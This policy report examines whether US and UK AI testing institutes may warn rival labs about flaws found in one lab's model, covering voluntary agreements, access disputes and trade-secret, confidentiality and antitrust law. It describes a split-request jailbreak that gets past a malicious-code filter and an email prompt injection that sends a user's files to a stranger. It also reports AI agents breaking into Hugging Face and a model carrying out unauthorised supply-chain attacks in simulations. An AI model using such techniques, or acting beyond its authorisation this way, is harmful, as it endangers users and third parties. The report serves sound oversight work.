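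If they are right, CAISI may no longer decide for itself whether to warn a rival lab. A White House official could order a warning that a cautious testing body would have hesitated to send, or block one to avoid embarrassing a favoured company. Critics quoted in the story feared officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more prominence and money.

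Either way, CAISI was in a weak position to resist. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. Even if the rules allowed cross-lab warnings, an institute with few staff and no permanent director might struggle to send them, because someone has to check that a flaw affects the second lab's model and then negotiate what to disclose.

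### The Accord and its auditors

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The list omits Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, and includes Meta and Nvidia, which have not announced one.

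The companies agreed to four layers of checks. First, they are to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether models break into systems they were not supposed to touch. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from all of them.

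None of these commitments requires a company to tell another company about a finding. Reports go to the company's own board, and each company has to fix problems only in its own models. The closest commitment is a promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. A lab might well describe a flaw at such a meeting to explain why it wants a particular standard, but it could also keep quiet without breaking the Accord.

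The Accord, as Mascellino describes it, also gives neither CAISI nor any other government tester a role in passing information between the signatories. It creates no legal requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

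An auditor could face much the same difficulty as CAISI. If two or three labs hired the same firm, its staff might notice a weakness that their clients shared, but auditors normally owe each client confidentiality, and they have less public authority than CAISI to justify speaking up. The White House's wording, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the auditor the job of monitoring "model safety" and includes no duty to report to the government or to other companies.

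The December meeting suggests another way for officials to reach several labs. According to the same story, the officials and the companies also discussed the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Those discoveries concern encryption that the companies' models had studied, not flaws in the models themselves. But officials could use a meeting like this to describe a shared weakness to all six competitors at once, without saying whose model had revealed it.

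## What do the British agreements say, and can Britain and the US exchange findings?

CAISI has not published its agreements, but the British government has published its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None mentions or forbids telling one developer about a finding on another's model. They are short statements of intent, mostly about economic growth and public services. The terms on which UK AISI tests a company's models are separate and do not appear to be public.

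The record is clearer on exchange between the two governments. UK AISI and CAISI have tested models together and shared results, although in September 2026 the White House asked two American labs to withhold new models from the British testers until US government testers had seen them.

### The three memoranda

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), UK AISI's parent department, made all three agreements in 2025. Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the first on 13 February, the day before Kyle renamed the institute. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about using AI to help people find government information and services. It mentions the institute in one sentence, in which the two sides agree to continue research on "the capabilities and security risks of AI systems" and to work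 together on reducing the risks. Because "AI systems" isn't limited to Anthropic's own, the sentence could cover lessons from a competitor's model, but its drafters probably didn't have that in mind. The only data the memorandum names is Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models.

The UK government's memorandum with OpenAI, published in July, has a section headed "technical information exchange". Under it, the company and UK AISI may develop "a new technical information sharing programme". The word "exchange" implies that the institute would share information with OpenAI as well as receive it. The institute knows things about how other companies' models behave that OpenAI doesn't, so the programme could become a way to pass warnings between labs. But the memorandum doesn't specify what information either side would share, and the word "may" doesn't commit anyone to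 starting the programme.

The December agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), is the most detailed. It promises the institute "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models and runs for 36 months, until about the end of 2028. It also promises more exchange of technical information about AI capabilities and their effects, including signs of accelerating progress, economic effects and "emerging security risks". A jailbreak that works on several labs' models would fit the last category, but that promise is about what Google DeepMind and the institute will discuss and doesn't mention anyone else.

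The same document says that taking part will neither help nor harm Google DeepMind "in any current or future competitive processes". This clause very probably covers only bidding for government contracts, which the surrounding sentences discuss, and not other advantages such as a tip about a rival's weakness. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda have a shorter version about procurement.

None of the three agreements has a clause on trade secrets or on who may publish test results. The closest thing to a confidentiality provision is a clause in the Google DeepMind agreement that bars each side from processing personal data for the other without a separate agreement, which would rarely affect sharing a jailbreak.

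Google DeepMind signed a second memorandum with UK AISI on the day the government published the first. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared access to data and ideas, and joint publications. The first topics were the monitoring of chains of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it answers) and AI's effect on the economy. Google DeepMind's own account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), calls the work "foundational security and safety research". Joint papers would reach every lab, but they would come from research that both sides meant to publish, and might not report a flaw that testers found a week before a launch.

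All three government memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, so their lack of a clause about other labs matters little. An official who told OpenAI about a flaw in Claude would not break any promise in them, and Anthropic could not sue under its memorandum. Any obstacles would come from the terms of access and the British law on confidential information.

### The unpublished terms of access

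The memoranda suggest that other arrangements exist. The Anthropic text refers to a partnership with UK AISI that is already under way, and the OpenAI text refers to expanding an "existing partnership". Each is also "without prejudice" to binding agreements, meaning it doesn't affect them. Lawyers use that phrase routinely, so it doesn't prove that a binding agreement exists. But Anthropic and OpenAI probably wanted some kind of signed promise before they gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

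Ministers tend to point to the memoranda when asked about the government's dealings with these companies. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a parliamentary question about procurement by listing the same three companies and telling members that they could read the "full details of these agreements" online (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The full memoranda are online, but they don't show what UK AISI promised in return for a model with its safeguards switched off.

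In the institute's 2023 founding paper, the UK government said it planned to ask companies for access that would let the institute's researchers "undertake unhindered safety evaluations and share the results, as appropriate". The government presumably raised this in negotiations, but outsiders cannot tell whether the companies agreed, or whether "share" meant more than sharing with other parts of government.

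Freedom of information requests have not revealed the testing terms. In September 2025 someone asked the Department for Culture, Media and Sport for its access agreements, memoranda and contracts with a long list of firms, including Anthropic. DCMS (2025) withheld everything on the grounds that answering would cost too much. That department doesn't run UK AISI, so its refusal isn't evidence of what the testing terms are. According to IT Brief UK, the response to another request, about the OpenAI memorandum, indicated that no trials of the technology had taken place under it. A request for the testing terms alone might avoid the cost limit, but DSIT could still object that releasing them would harm the companies' commercial interests.

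Microsoft also agreed a partnership with the institute in May 2026, covering tests of high-risk capabilities and of safeguards. The institute announced it in a blog post, as it did the research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

### What the institute and ministers say about results

In public, UK AISI usually describes sharing its findings with the company whose model it tested and the rest of the British government, though its wording is sometimes loose enough to include other companies.

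In its 2024 paper on evaluations, Britain's AI Safety Institute listed information exchange as one of its three core functions and promised "clear information-sharing channels" with private companies, policymakers, academics and the public. In its founding paper, it said these channels would be voluntary and subject to existing privacy and data rules. Neither document explains whether a company would hear about anything besides its own model.

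The 2024 paper also gives a reason for secrecy unrelated to labs' trade secrets. The institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the results. If testers told a second lab exactly how they broke the first lab's model, the second lab could train its model against that one attack. The model would then do well on the test but might still be vulnerable to similar attacks. To protect the test, the testers would have to give a vaguer warning, which would be harder for the second lab to act on.

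According to a UK government factsheet published in December 2025 about the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, findings feed into "day-to-day engagement with AI companies" and help to strengthen safeguards "in partnership with AI companies". This could mean that each company hears only about its own model, or that what the institute learns from one company informs its conversations with the others. Experienced testers probably do apply some general lessons from their work with OpenAI when they meet with Anthropic, for example. But the factsheet doesn't describe officials telling one company about a specific flaw in another's model.

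Answers to Parliament are more guarded. In January 2026 a member asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests or can use, because of commercial and security sensitivities, and that the institute aims to publish results where it can. In March a member asked what the department held on the institute's assessment of xAI's Grok. Narayan repeated that the government does not give a running commentary, and did not confirm that the institute had assessed Grok.

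This policy would make it harder to warn other labs. If officials will not tell Parliament that they have tested a particular model, they can hardly tell a competitor that they found a vulnerability in it, so any warning would probably have to leave out the model's name.

In the most relevant answer, dated 27 March 2026, Narayan wrote that the institute's close collaboration with industry "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks". Narayan then wrote that the institute's tests had found many vulnerabilities, which labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed before release. That suggests the ordinary arrangement, in which each lab hears about its own model. Narayan added that government departments use the institute's insights to manage risks to critical national infrastructure, but did not mention findings going to other labs.

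Another answer that year, on the *Artificial Intelligence* page of the site Parallel Parliament, credits the findings with "tangible changes to AI models before deployment". It says more than 30 models were tested, a figure Narayan (2025) had given in *Artificial Intelligence* the previous October.

The clearest official statement that everyone should benefit from the institute's findings came in a House of Lords debate in January 2026, when a minister said the institute "publishes findings so that we can all take account of them", according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. That includes rival labs, but they would learn of a finding at the same time as everyone else, and only if the institute chose to publish it.

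None of these statements mentions telling one developer about another's model. But no one asked about it, and a minister has little reason to volunteer a practice that companies might dislike, so the omission is only modest evidence that it doesn't happen. Members of Parliament have concentrated on what companies must tell the government. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asks what reporting requirements apply to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments are still enough. Narayan had defended the voluntary system in August without ruling out legislation, as eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported. A law on testing could also specify who is told the results.

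### Exchange between London and Washington

The British and American institutes have had another memorandum of understanding since April 2024, under which they were to develop tests for the most advanced models together. The US Department of Commerce promised "information-sharing, close cooperation, and expert personnel exchanges" in *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The AI Security Institute summarises it as an agreement to test models jointly and to share research insights, experts and "model access". Sharing model access goes further than sharing a report, because the second institute can then run its own attacks on the model.

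Both institutes acted on the agreement within months. By June UK AISI had shared its results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the US institute, which in August planned to collaborate with UK AISI on safety feedback for OpenAI and Anthropic. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, tied that plan to the April agreement. Joint feedback makes sense only if each institute can see the other's findings, so both companies must have expected the institutes to share results from their models.

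The British and US institutes then jointly tested models from two rival companies before release. They published their evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. The testers were well placed to notice any weakness the two models shared, unless internal barriers separated the teams testing each one.

The cooperation continued after the change of president. Both institutes worked on the security of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2025, and that September the two governments signed a broader technology agreement. One clause in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom is about advancing the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI, and mentions best practice in measurement and standards, a better understanding of the most advanced models, and staff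 exchanges. Unlike the British summary of the 2024 agreement, the clause doesn't mention model access, perhaps because the 2024 agreement already covered it.

UK AISI and CAISI were still exchanging results in the summer of 2026. In July, UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which trailed the leading closed American models on hacking ability. Some weeks earlier, the US administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models. The instruction may have allowed reports on Chinese models, or officials may not have minded a report that appeared on a British website.

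One institute can share a finding with the other, at least when the developer has agreed to work with both. Nothing public shows that the institutes share findings automatically or may do so without asking the lab. It is less clear whether they can share a finding when only one has an agreement. By December 2025 UK AISI had worked with Google DeepMind for two years, but CAISI didn't announce its agreement with the company until May 2026. If UK AISI had sent CAISI a finding on Gemini in between, CAISI would have received it without an announced agreement with Google. Ministers have said they want allies to benefit, and UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records Kyle's statement that the institute's research "will be shared with our allies". The statement doesn't distinguish between research and confidential test results.

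An exchange between governments could indirectly lead to a warning for a rival lab, without anyone naming the first company. For example, UK AISI could find a jailbreak in Claude and describe it to CAISI. If CAISI then found that the same jailbreak worked on Grok, it could tell xAI about the problem in Grok without mentioning Claude. Restrictions on how CAISI may use the finding could forbid even this, but outsiders could not tell where CAISI got the idea.

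### Australia and Germany

Britain made two more agreements with allies in 2026. Ministers announced a memorandum with Australia on 25 May. Under it, the two countries' institutes will share information on frontier AI capabilities, work on best practice in evaluation and "share research findings", according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes the aim as sharing "information and expertise" on emerging capabilities and risks and on how to test AI systems. According to the overview, the Australian institute was still being set up.

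"Research findings" could include the results of a pre-deployment test, but the phrase more naturally refers to the kind of work the institute publishes anyway. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute* uses the same phrase and doesn't mention access to models, which the American agreement included.

The joint statement with Germany followed on 30 June. UK AISI describes it as a commitment to collaborate so that developers build advanced AI safely and governments understand and manage its risks. That description includes no promise to share findings, so the statement is weaker evidence of exchange than the Australian memorandum. Neither agreement does much to get findings to rival labs, since nearly all the leading Western developers are American. A 2024 partnership with Canada, which covers shared expertise and staff secondments, might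 matter a little more because Cohere is Canadian.

### The dispute over access in autumn 2026

All of this depends on American companies giving Britain their models, and in 2026 the American government began to restrict that access. The June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barred all foreign nationals from using either model, and the wording made no exception for Britain's testers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reported that the ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and that the reasons for it included a disagreement over a perceived jailbreak.

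In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. The company said it had made the model available only to a set of American organisations and was working with the US government to add "domestic and international partners" as quickly as possible. The omission caused fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

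The British government played down reports that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI's pre-release testing. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's newest model the week before. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that Anthropic had given the institute its Mythos preview in April, so withholding one model might not reflect a policy.

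On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had, as a matter of policy, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British until the US government had tested them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, gives Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. None of these sources spoke on the record, and both companies declined to comment.

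The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had reportedly helped to stop CAISI publishing. The senior official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, which fits the official's claim only if American testers had already finished with it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts two occasions within a month when Anthropic declined to submit a model, but the other reports name only Mythos 5.1.

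The reports describe a limit on access to models, and none of them mentions findings. But if American testers go first for the stated purpose, to repair American systems, they would have a reason not to tell UK AISI what a new model can break into until British testers can examine it themselves.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request, so developers could again give Britain early access without displeasing Washington. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), another Reuters story, noted that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relayed the Telegraph's account that Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes, and that the restored access covered Google DeepMind's unreleased models as well as those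 of the two companies named in September. Neither story mentions a condition that American testers must still go first, but the parties could easily agree to one privately, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

The gap lasted about a month, and it shows how a lack of access to a model could prevent a warning. On 28 September, UK AISI published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Before Anthropic released its newest model, UK AISI could not have checked whether it had the same tendency. Anthropic could read the evaluation, but UK AISI could not tell it how its own model compared.

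The White House could make the same request again. Google DeepMind's promise of priority access is not binding, and DSIT cannot enforce any of the three memoranda if a company puts its own government's wishes first.

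## Would the law stop an official from warning a rival lab?

Outsiders can't see the terms on which the two institutes test unreleased models. If those terms don't cover warning a rival lab, or the tested lab refuses consent, the general law applies. In the United States, an official who passed on a lab's confidential details would probably commit a crime, while one who described only a general type of flaw probably would not. British law is less strict. The lab could sue, but a judge might excuse a warning that protected the public. No court in either country appears to have ruled on a case like this.

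Suppose testers find that lab A's filter, which blocks requests for malicious code, fails when a user splits the request into several harmless-looking questions. Lab A has refused to let the finding be shared. An official wants to tell lab B and drafts two messages. The detailed message names lab A, explains how its filter works and includes the prompts that get past it. The general message only advises lab B to check whether its own filter catches requests split into parts.

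### The Trade Secrets Act

The main American obstacle is the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authority, certain business information they received through their work. This covers trade secrets and anything that relates to a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus". A convicted official loses their job and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

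The ban covers disclosure "in any manner or to any extent", so a phone call to one engineer can break it as easily as a published report. It has no exception for warnings that serve the public. The ban would almost certainly cover the detailed message, because the official learned how lab A's filter works through an official test.

The law is much harder to apply to the general message, since it describes a technique that anyone might try. A prosecutor could still argue that the message "relates to" lab A's operations, especially if lab B can guess whose model it came from. The official could reduce this risk by first trying split requests on lab B's public model and reporting only what happened there. The law punishes disclosure, and using lab A's results to choose the next test isn't disclosure, although lab A's agreement might restrict that use.

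A director's approval would not make the detailed message legal. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Act applies to disclosures an agency officially decides to make, not only to leaks by individual employees. The Court also held that an agency's regulation counts as legal authority only if it rests on a power that Congress granted. It found that the regulations in that case, which carried out a presidential order on discrimination by government contractors, did not qualify.

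Executive Order 14409 is a weak basis for a detailed warning. Its text in the Federal Register tells agencies to share some assessments "as appropriate", but also requires them to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". Congress has separately told NIST to develop voluntary standards and best practices for AI. Those laws would support a general warning much better than the disclosure of one company's filter design.

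Prosecutions are rare. *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from TRAC, a research group that compiles federal court data, listed two for fiscal year 2026 as of that August. Prosecutors must also prove that the official knew the disclosure was forbidden, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived Department of Justice manual. Even so, an agency's lawyers would probably stop the detailed message from being sent. Lab A could also ask a court to block the disclosure as unlawful agency action if it learned of the plan in time.

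Some testers may fall outside the Act because contractors run most of the national laboratories in the TRAINS Taskforce, and the contractors' staff are generally not federal employees. Those staff would still be bound by their own contracts and by any agreements they signed to get access to the model.

If the testing agreement doesn't promise confidentiality, lab A would have trouble getting compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto objected that the Environmental Protection Agency could use its pesticide data when reviewing competitors' products, and could disclose some of it. The Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for data it had received under an express legal promise of confidentiality. Without such a promise, Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy, and the Trade Secrets Act alone did not amount to one. Even if the government owed lab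 A no compensation, the Act's criminal ban on unauthorized disclosure would still apply.

### Who owns a jailbreak that the testers invented?

American freedom of information and joint research laws treat information a company supplied, such as the filter design, differently from information the government produced, such as the testers' prompts.

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outsiders. It applies to public requests for records and doesn't by itself forbid an official from sending a warning. But in 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least as much information as the exemption does. Officials therefore generally need legal authority to disclose information that fits the exemption.

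Since 2019, companies have been able to meet the test for "confidential" more easily. Courts used to ask whether releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. The Supreme Court dropped that test, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*. Information now qualifies at least when its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The department advises agencies that they can give this assurance implicitly, for instance through how they have long treated similar material.

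Lab A's filter design would very likely qualify. If the agreement had no confidentiality clause, lab A could point to NIST's past conduct. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that the agency declined to give reporters its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic because of "commercial sensitivities". A company could reasonably expect an agency that keeps the agreements confidential to do the same with details of the models.

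The exemption covers only records that the government obtained from someone outside it. Older guidance from the OIP, the Justice Department's office for information policy, excludes information generated within an agency, even when it is valuable and cost a lot to produce. On that reading, the prompts and the testers' scores are the government's own information, so the exemption would not cover them. However, courts have applied the exemption to agency documents that repeat or reveal what a company supplied. A list of exactly which prompts pass and which fail could reveal how the filter works, though a single successful prompt would reveal much less.

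The law on cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) separates the two kinds of information more clearly. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a* bars disclosure of trade secrets or confidential business information that the government obtained from a CRADA partner. The director of the federal laboratory "may" protect results of the research for up to five years, if they would have counted as confidential had they come from the partner. The agency can allow up to 30 years for material such as nuclear technology.

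If lab A had signed a CRADA, the testers' prompts would fall into the second group, and NIST could choose whether to protect them. Lab A's lawyers would probably have asked for that protection before handing over the model. Five years is far longer than most jailbreaks stay useful, so a promise to protect the prompts for all five years would in practice rule out a warning.

CAISI's agreements with the labs may or may not be CRADAs. The law defines a CRADA by what each side contributes, whatever the agreement is called. The government provides staff, services or equipment but no money, and the partner provides resources for a specified research project. Pre-deployment testing seems to fit that description fairly well, although NIST could be relying on another legal power. Agencies must keep a record of every CRADA they sign, so a freedom of information request for that list might be an easier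 way to find out than requesting the agreements themselves.

CRADAs could also help the official send the general message. Organisations that join NIST's AI consortium sign one, and NIST is restarting a group within the consortium to share ways of evaluating AI for chemical and biological risks. A similar group on cybersecurity could easily share advice to test for split requests without mentioning lab A.

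### If the test was classified

Classification would stop the official more firmly than any rule about trade secrets, and it can apply to tests under both CAISI's newest agreements and the executive order. A classified finding can go only to people who hold a security clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for their work. Giving it to anyone else can lead to prosecution under the espionage laws, which carry much longer sentences than the Trade Secrets Act.

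Some employees at lab B may have clearances, since several labs do work for the US military. The official could warn them, but they could not tell uncleared engineers, who might be the only people able to repair the filter. The warning would be useful only after someone declassified the finding or approved a version without the sensitive parts.

Even the general message could be classified if officials consider the technique itself sensitive. But the rules let an agency head share classified information in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to life. A filter failure that let through malicious code would rarely meet that standard, but one that let through usable help with a nerve agent might.

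Nuclear findings are a special case because US law treats most information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. If a model produced such information, officials could not include it in a warning to an engineer without a security clearance, even if the test itself was unclassified.

### British law

No British law makes it a general crime for officials to disclose business secrets. A UK AISI official who sent the detailed message would mainly have to worry about the duty of confidence, a judge-made rule that applies even without a contract. Under the test from *Coco v A.N. Clark* (1968), lab A would have to show that the information was confidential, that lab A had shared it in circumstances that implied a duty to keep it confidential, and that someone used it without permission, to lab A's detriment.

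Lab A's filter design would meet this test easily. The prompts are less certain to meet it, because lab A never gave them to anyone. The general message contains almost nothing that belongs to lab A. If lab A won, a court could award it damages or order the official to stop. If lab A had a binding contract with the institute, it could also sue for breach of contract.

British courts can excuse a breach of confidence that serves the public interest. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines for the police gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because inaccurate readings could lead to wrongful convictions. A fault in a safety filter is a fairly close parallel, although lab A might already be repairing it.

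Who receives the information also matters. In *W v Egdell* (1989), the same court accepted that a psychiatrist could send a confidential report about a dangerous patient to the hospital and the Home Office, which were responsible for the patient's detention. Lab B can protect its own users, which helps the official's case, but it is also a competitor that would profit from lab A's secrets. A judge would probably ask why the general message wasn't enough.

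The duty would still apply to an informal tip. In 2016 the Supreme Court ruled against the tax authority, HMRC, after a senior official discussed a businessman's tax affairs with journalists off the record. HMRC also has a statutory duty of confidentiality, which UK AISI does not appear to have, but the case suggests that judges take off-the-record conversations seriously.

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 matters less here than its American counterpart, because its exemptions apply when someone requests information and the Act doesn't change officials' other powers to disclose. One exemption covers information that a public body obtained from someone else, where releasing it would be a breach of confidence that someone could sue over. Another covers trade secrets and releases that would harm commercial interests, but officials have to weigh that harm against the public interest.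 Others cover national security and international relations.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some disclosures a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, but only on certain subjects, including security and intelligence, defence, and international relations. Most flaws in a chatbot's filter would fall outside the Act, though it might cover a flaw that an intelligence agency had found or that CAISI had described to UK AISI in confidence. The House of Lords confirmed in 2002 that the Act has no public-interest defence. However, officials may disclose information in accordance with their official duty, so UK AISI's approval could make a disclosure lawful under this Act, whereas CAISI's approval would not satisfy the American Trade Secrets Act.

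### Could lab B get into trouble for listening?

Lab B's lawyers might not want the detailed message. If an official unlawfully disclosed lab A's trade secret and lab B used it knowing the disclosure was unlawful, lab A could sue lab B under American trade secrets law. Antitrust law is another concern because it forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and courts may treat an exchange of sensitive information as evidence of such an agreement.

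Lab B's antitrust risk is probably much lower if it receives the information through a government body. The US government is not subject to the main federal antitrust law, the Sherman Act, and a message from an official to lab B does not involve an agreement with lab A, which in this example objected. The subject of the message also lowers the risk, because in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, unlike sharing prices or business plans. Details of an unreleased model are closer to business plans, so lab B would be safer receiving only the general message.

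Government involvement does not give companies immunity from antitrust law, though. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and accepted their scheme to support gasoline prices. The Supreme Court held that the officials' approval could not protect the companies unless Congress had authorized it. Competitors can also collude through a middleman without speaking to each other. If officials told every lab when its rivals planned to launch, or used a warning to arrange a joint delay, CAISI's role as the go-between would do little to protect the labs.

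A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 shows why labs are nervous. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). A warning about a filter is a different matter, but if CAISI warned five labs and all five then postponed a launch, subscribers could make a similar claim about the delay. Each lab would have a good defence if it had decided on its own to postpone.

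According to the same story, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. They disagreed about talks between companies, which carry more antitrust risk than a warning from an official. If the official sends the same technical advice to each lab separately, Altman's view seems right, and a waiver would add little. A waiver would matter more if the labs wanted to meet and agree on a common fix.

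For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists about a waiver. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could state that labs may receive warnings about flaws from a government tester, which would probably reassure lab B's lawyers. It would not protect the official from liability under the Trade Secrets Act.

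### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Congress has already made an exception like this for cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets the government collect and distribute threat information, and lets companies share it with the government and one another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Companies that take part get limits on their liability and exemption from freedom of information requests, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains. They also get antitrust protection and limits on how regulators can use what they share, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*.

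These protections apply to "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. A jailbreak may not count as an indicator, although the term covers security vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a security control. The Act defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data, whereas Lab A's filter exists mainly to protect other people from what a user might do with the model's answer. The Act also excludes actions that only violate a consumer's terms of service, and typing clever prompts into one's own chatbot account may fall under that exclusion.

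Neither message therefore fits the Act well. A lawyer could argue that the malicious code threatens other people's computers, but the flaw in the filter threatens them at most indirectly. Other flaws in AI models fit much better. For example, if hidden text in an email could make an AI assistant send its owner's files to a stranger, that flaw would directly threaten the confidentiality of data. For such a finding, the Act might even help supply the legal authority that the Trade Secrets Act requires, although companies can still mark what they share as proprietary.

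The Act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but only until 11 December unless Congress renews it. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods. A security executive quoted in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) said the lapse had led some organisations to pause their sharing programmes until the protections returned.

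Business groups want the annual defence bill to renew the information-sharing law for ten years (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Another lapse in the law would directly affect GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, but would hardly change the position of an official with a jailbreak to report.

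## What have the institutes told the developers whose models they tested?

Trade secret law rarely stops testers from telling a company about flaws in its own model, because the company already owns the secrets involved. This private feedback is the best documented use that CAISI and UK AISI make of their findings. Most of the detail comes from two company posts of 12 September 2025: OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both companies would rather describe flaws they have repaired than flaws they have not.

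### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent is a version of OpenAI's chatbot that browses websites, runs code and acts for its user, sometimes while logged in to the user's accounts. OpenAI launched it on 17 July 2025. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system fitted together. The team then attacked the product after its release. Until then CAISI had mainly measured what OpenAI's models could do in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology, so looking for security holes in a product was new to both CAISI and OpenAI.

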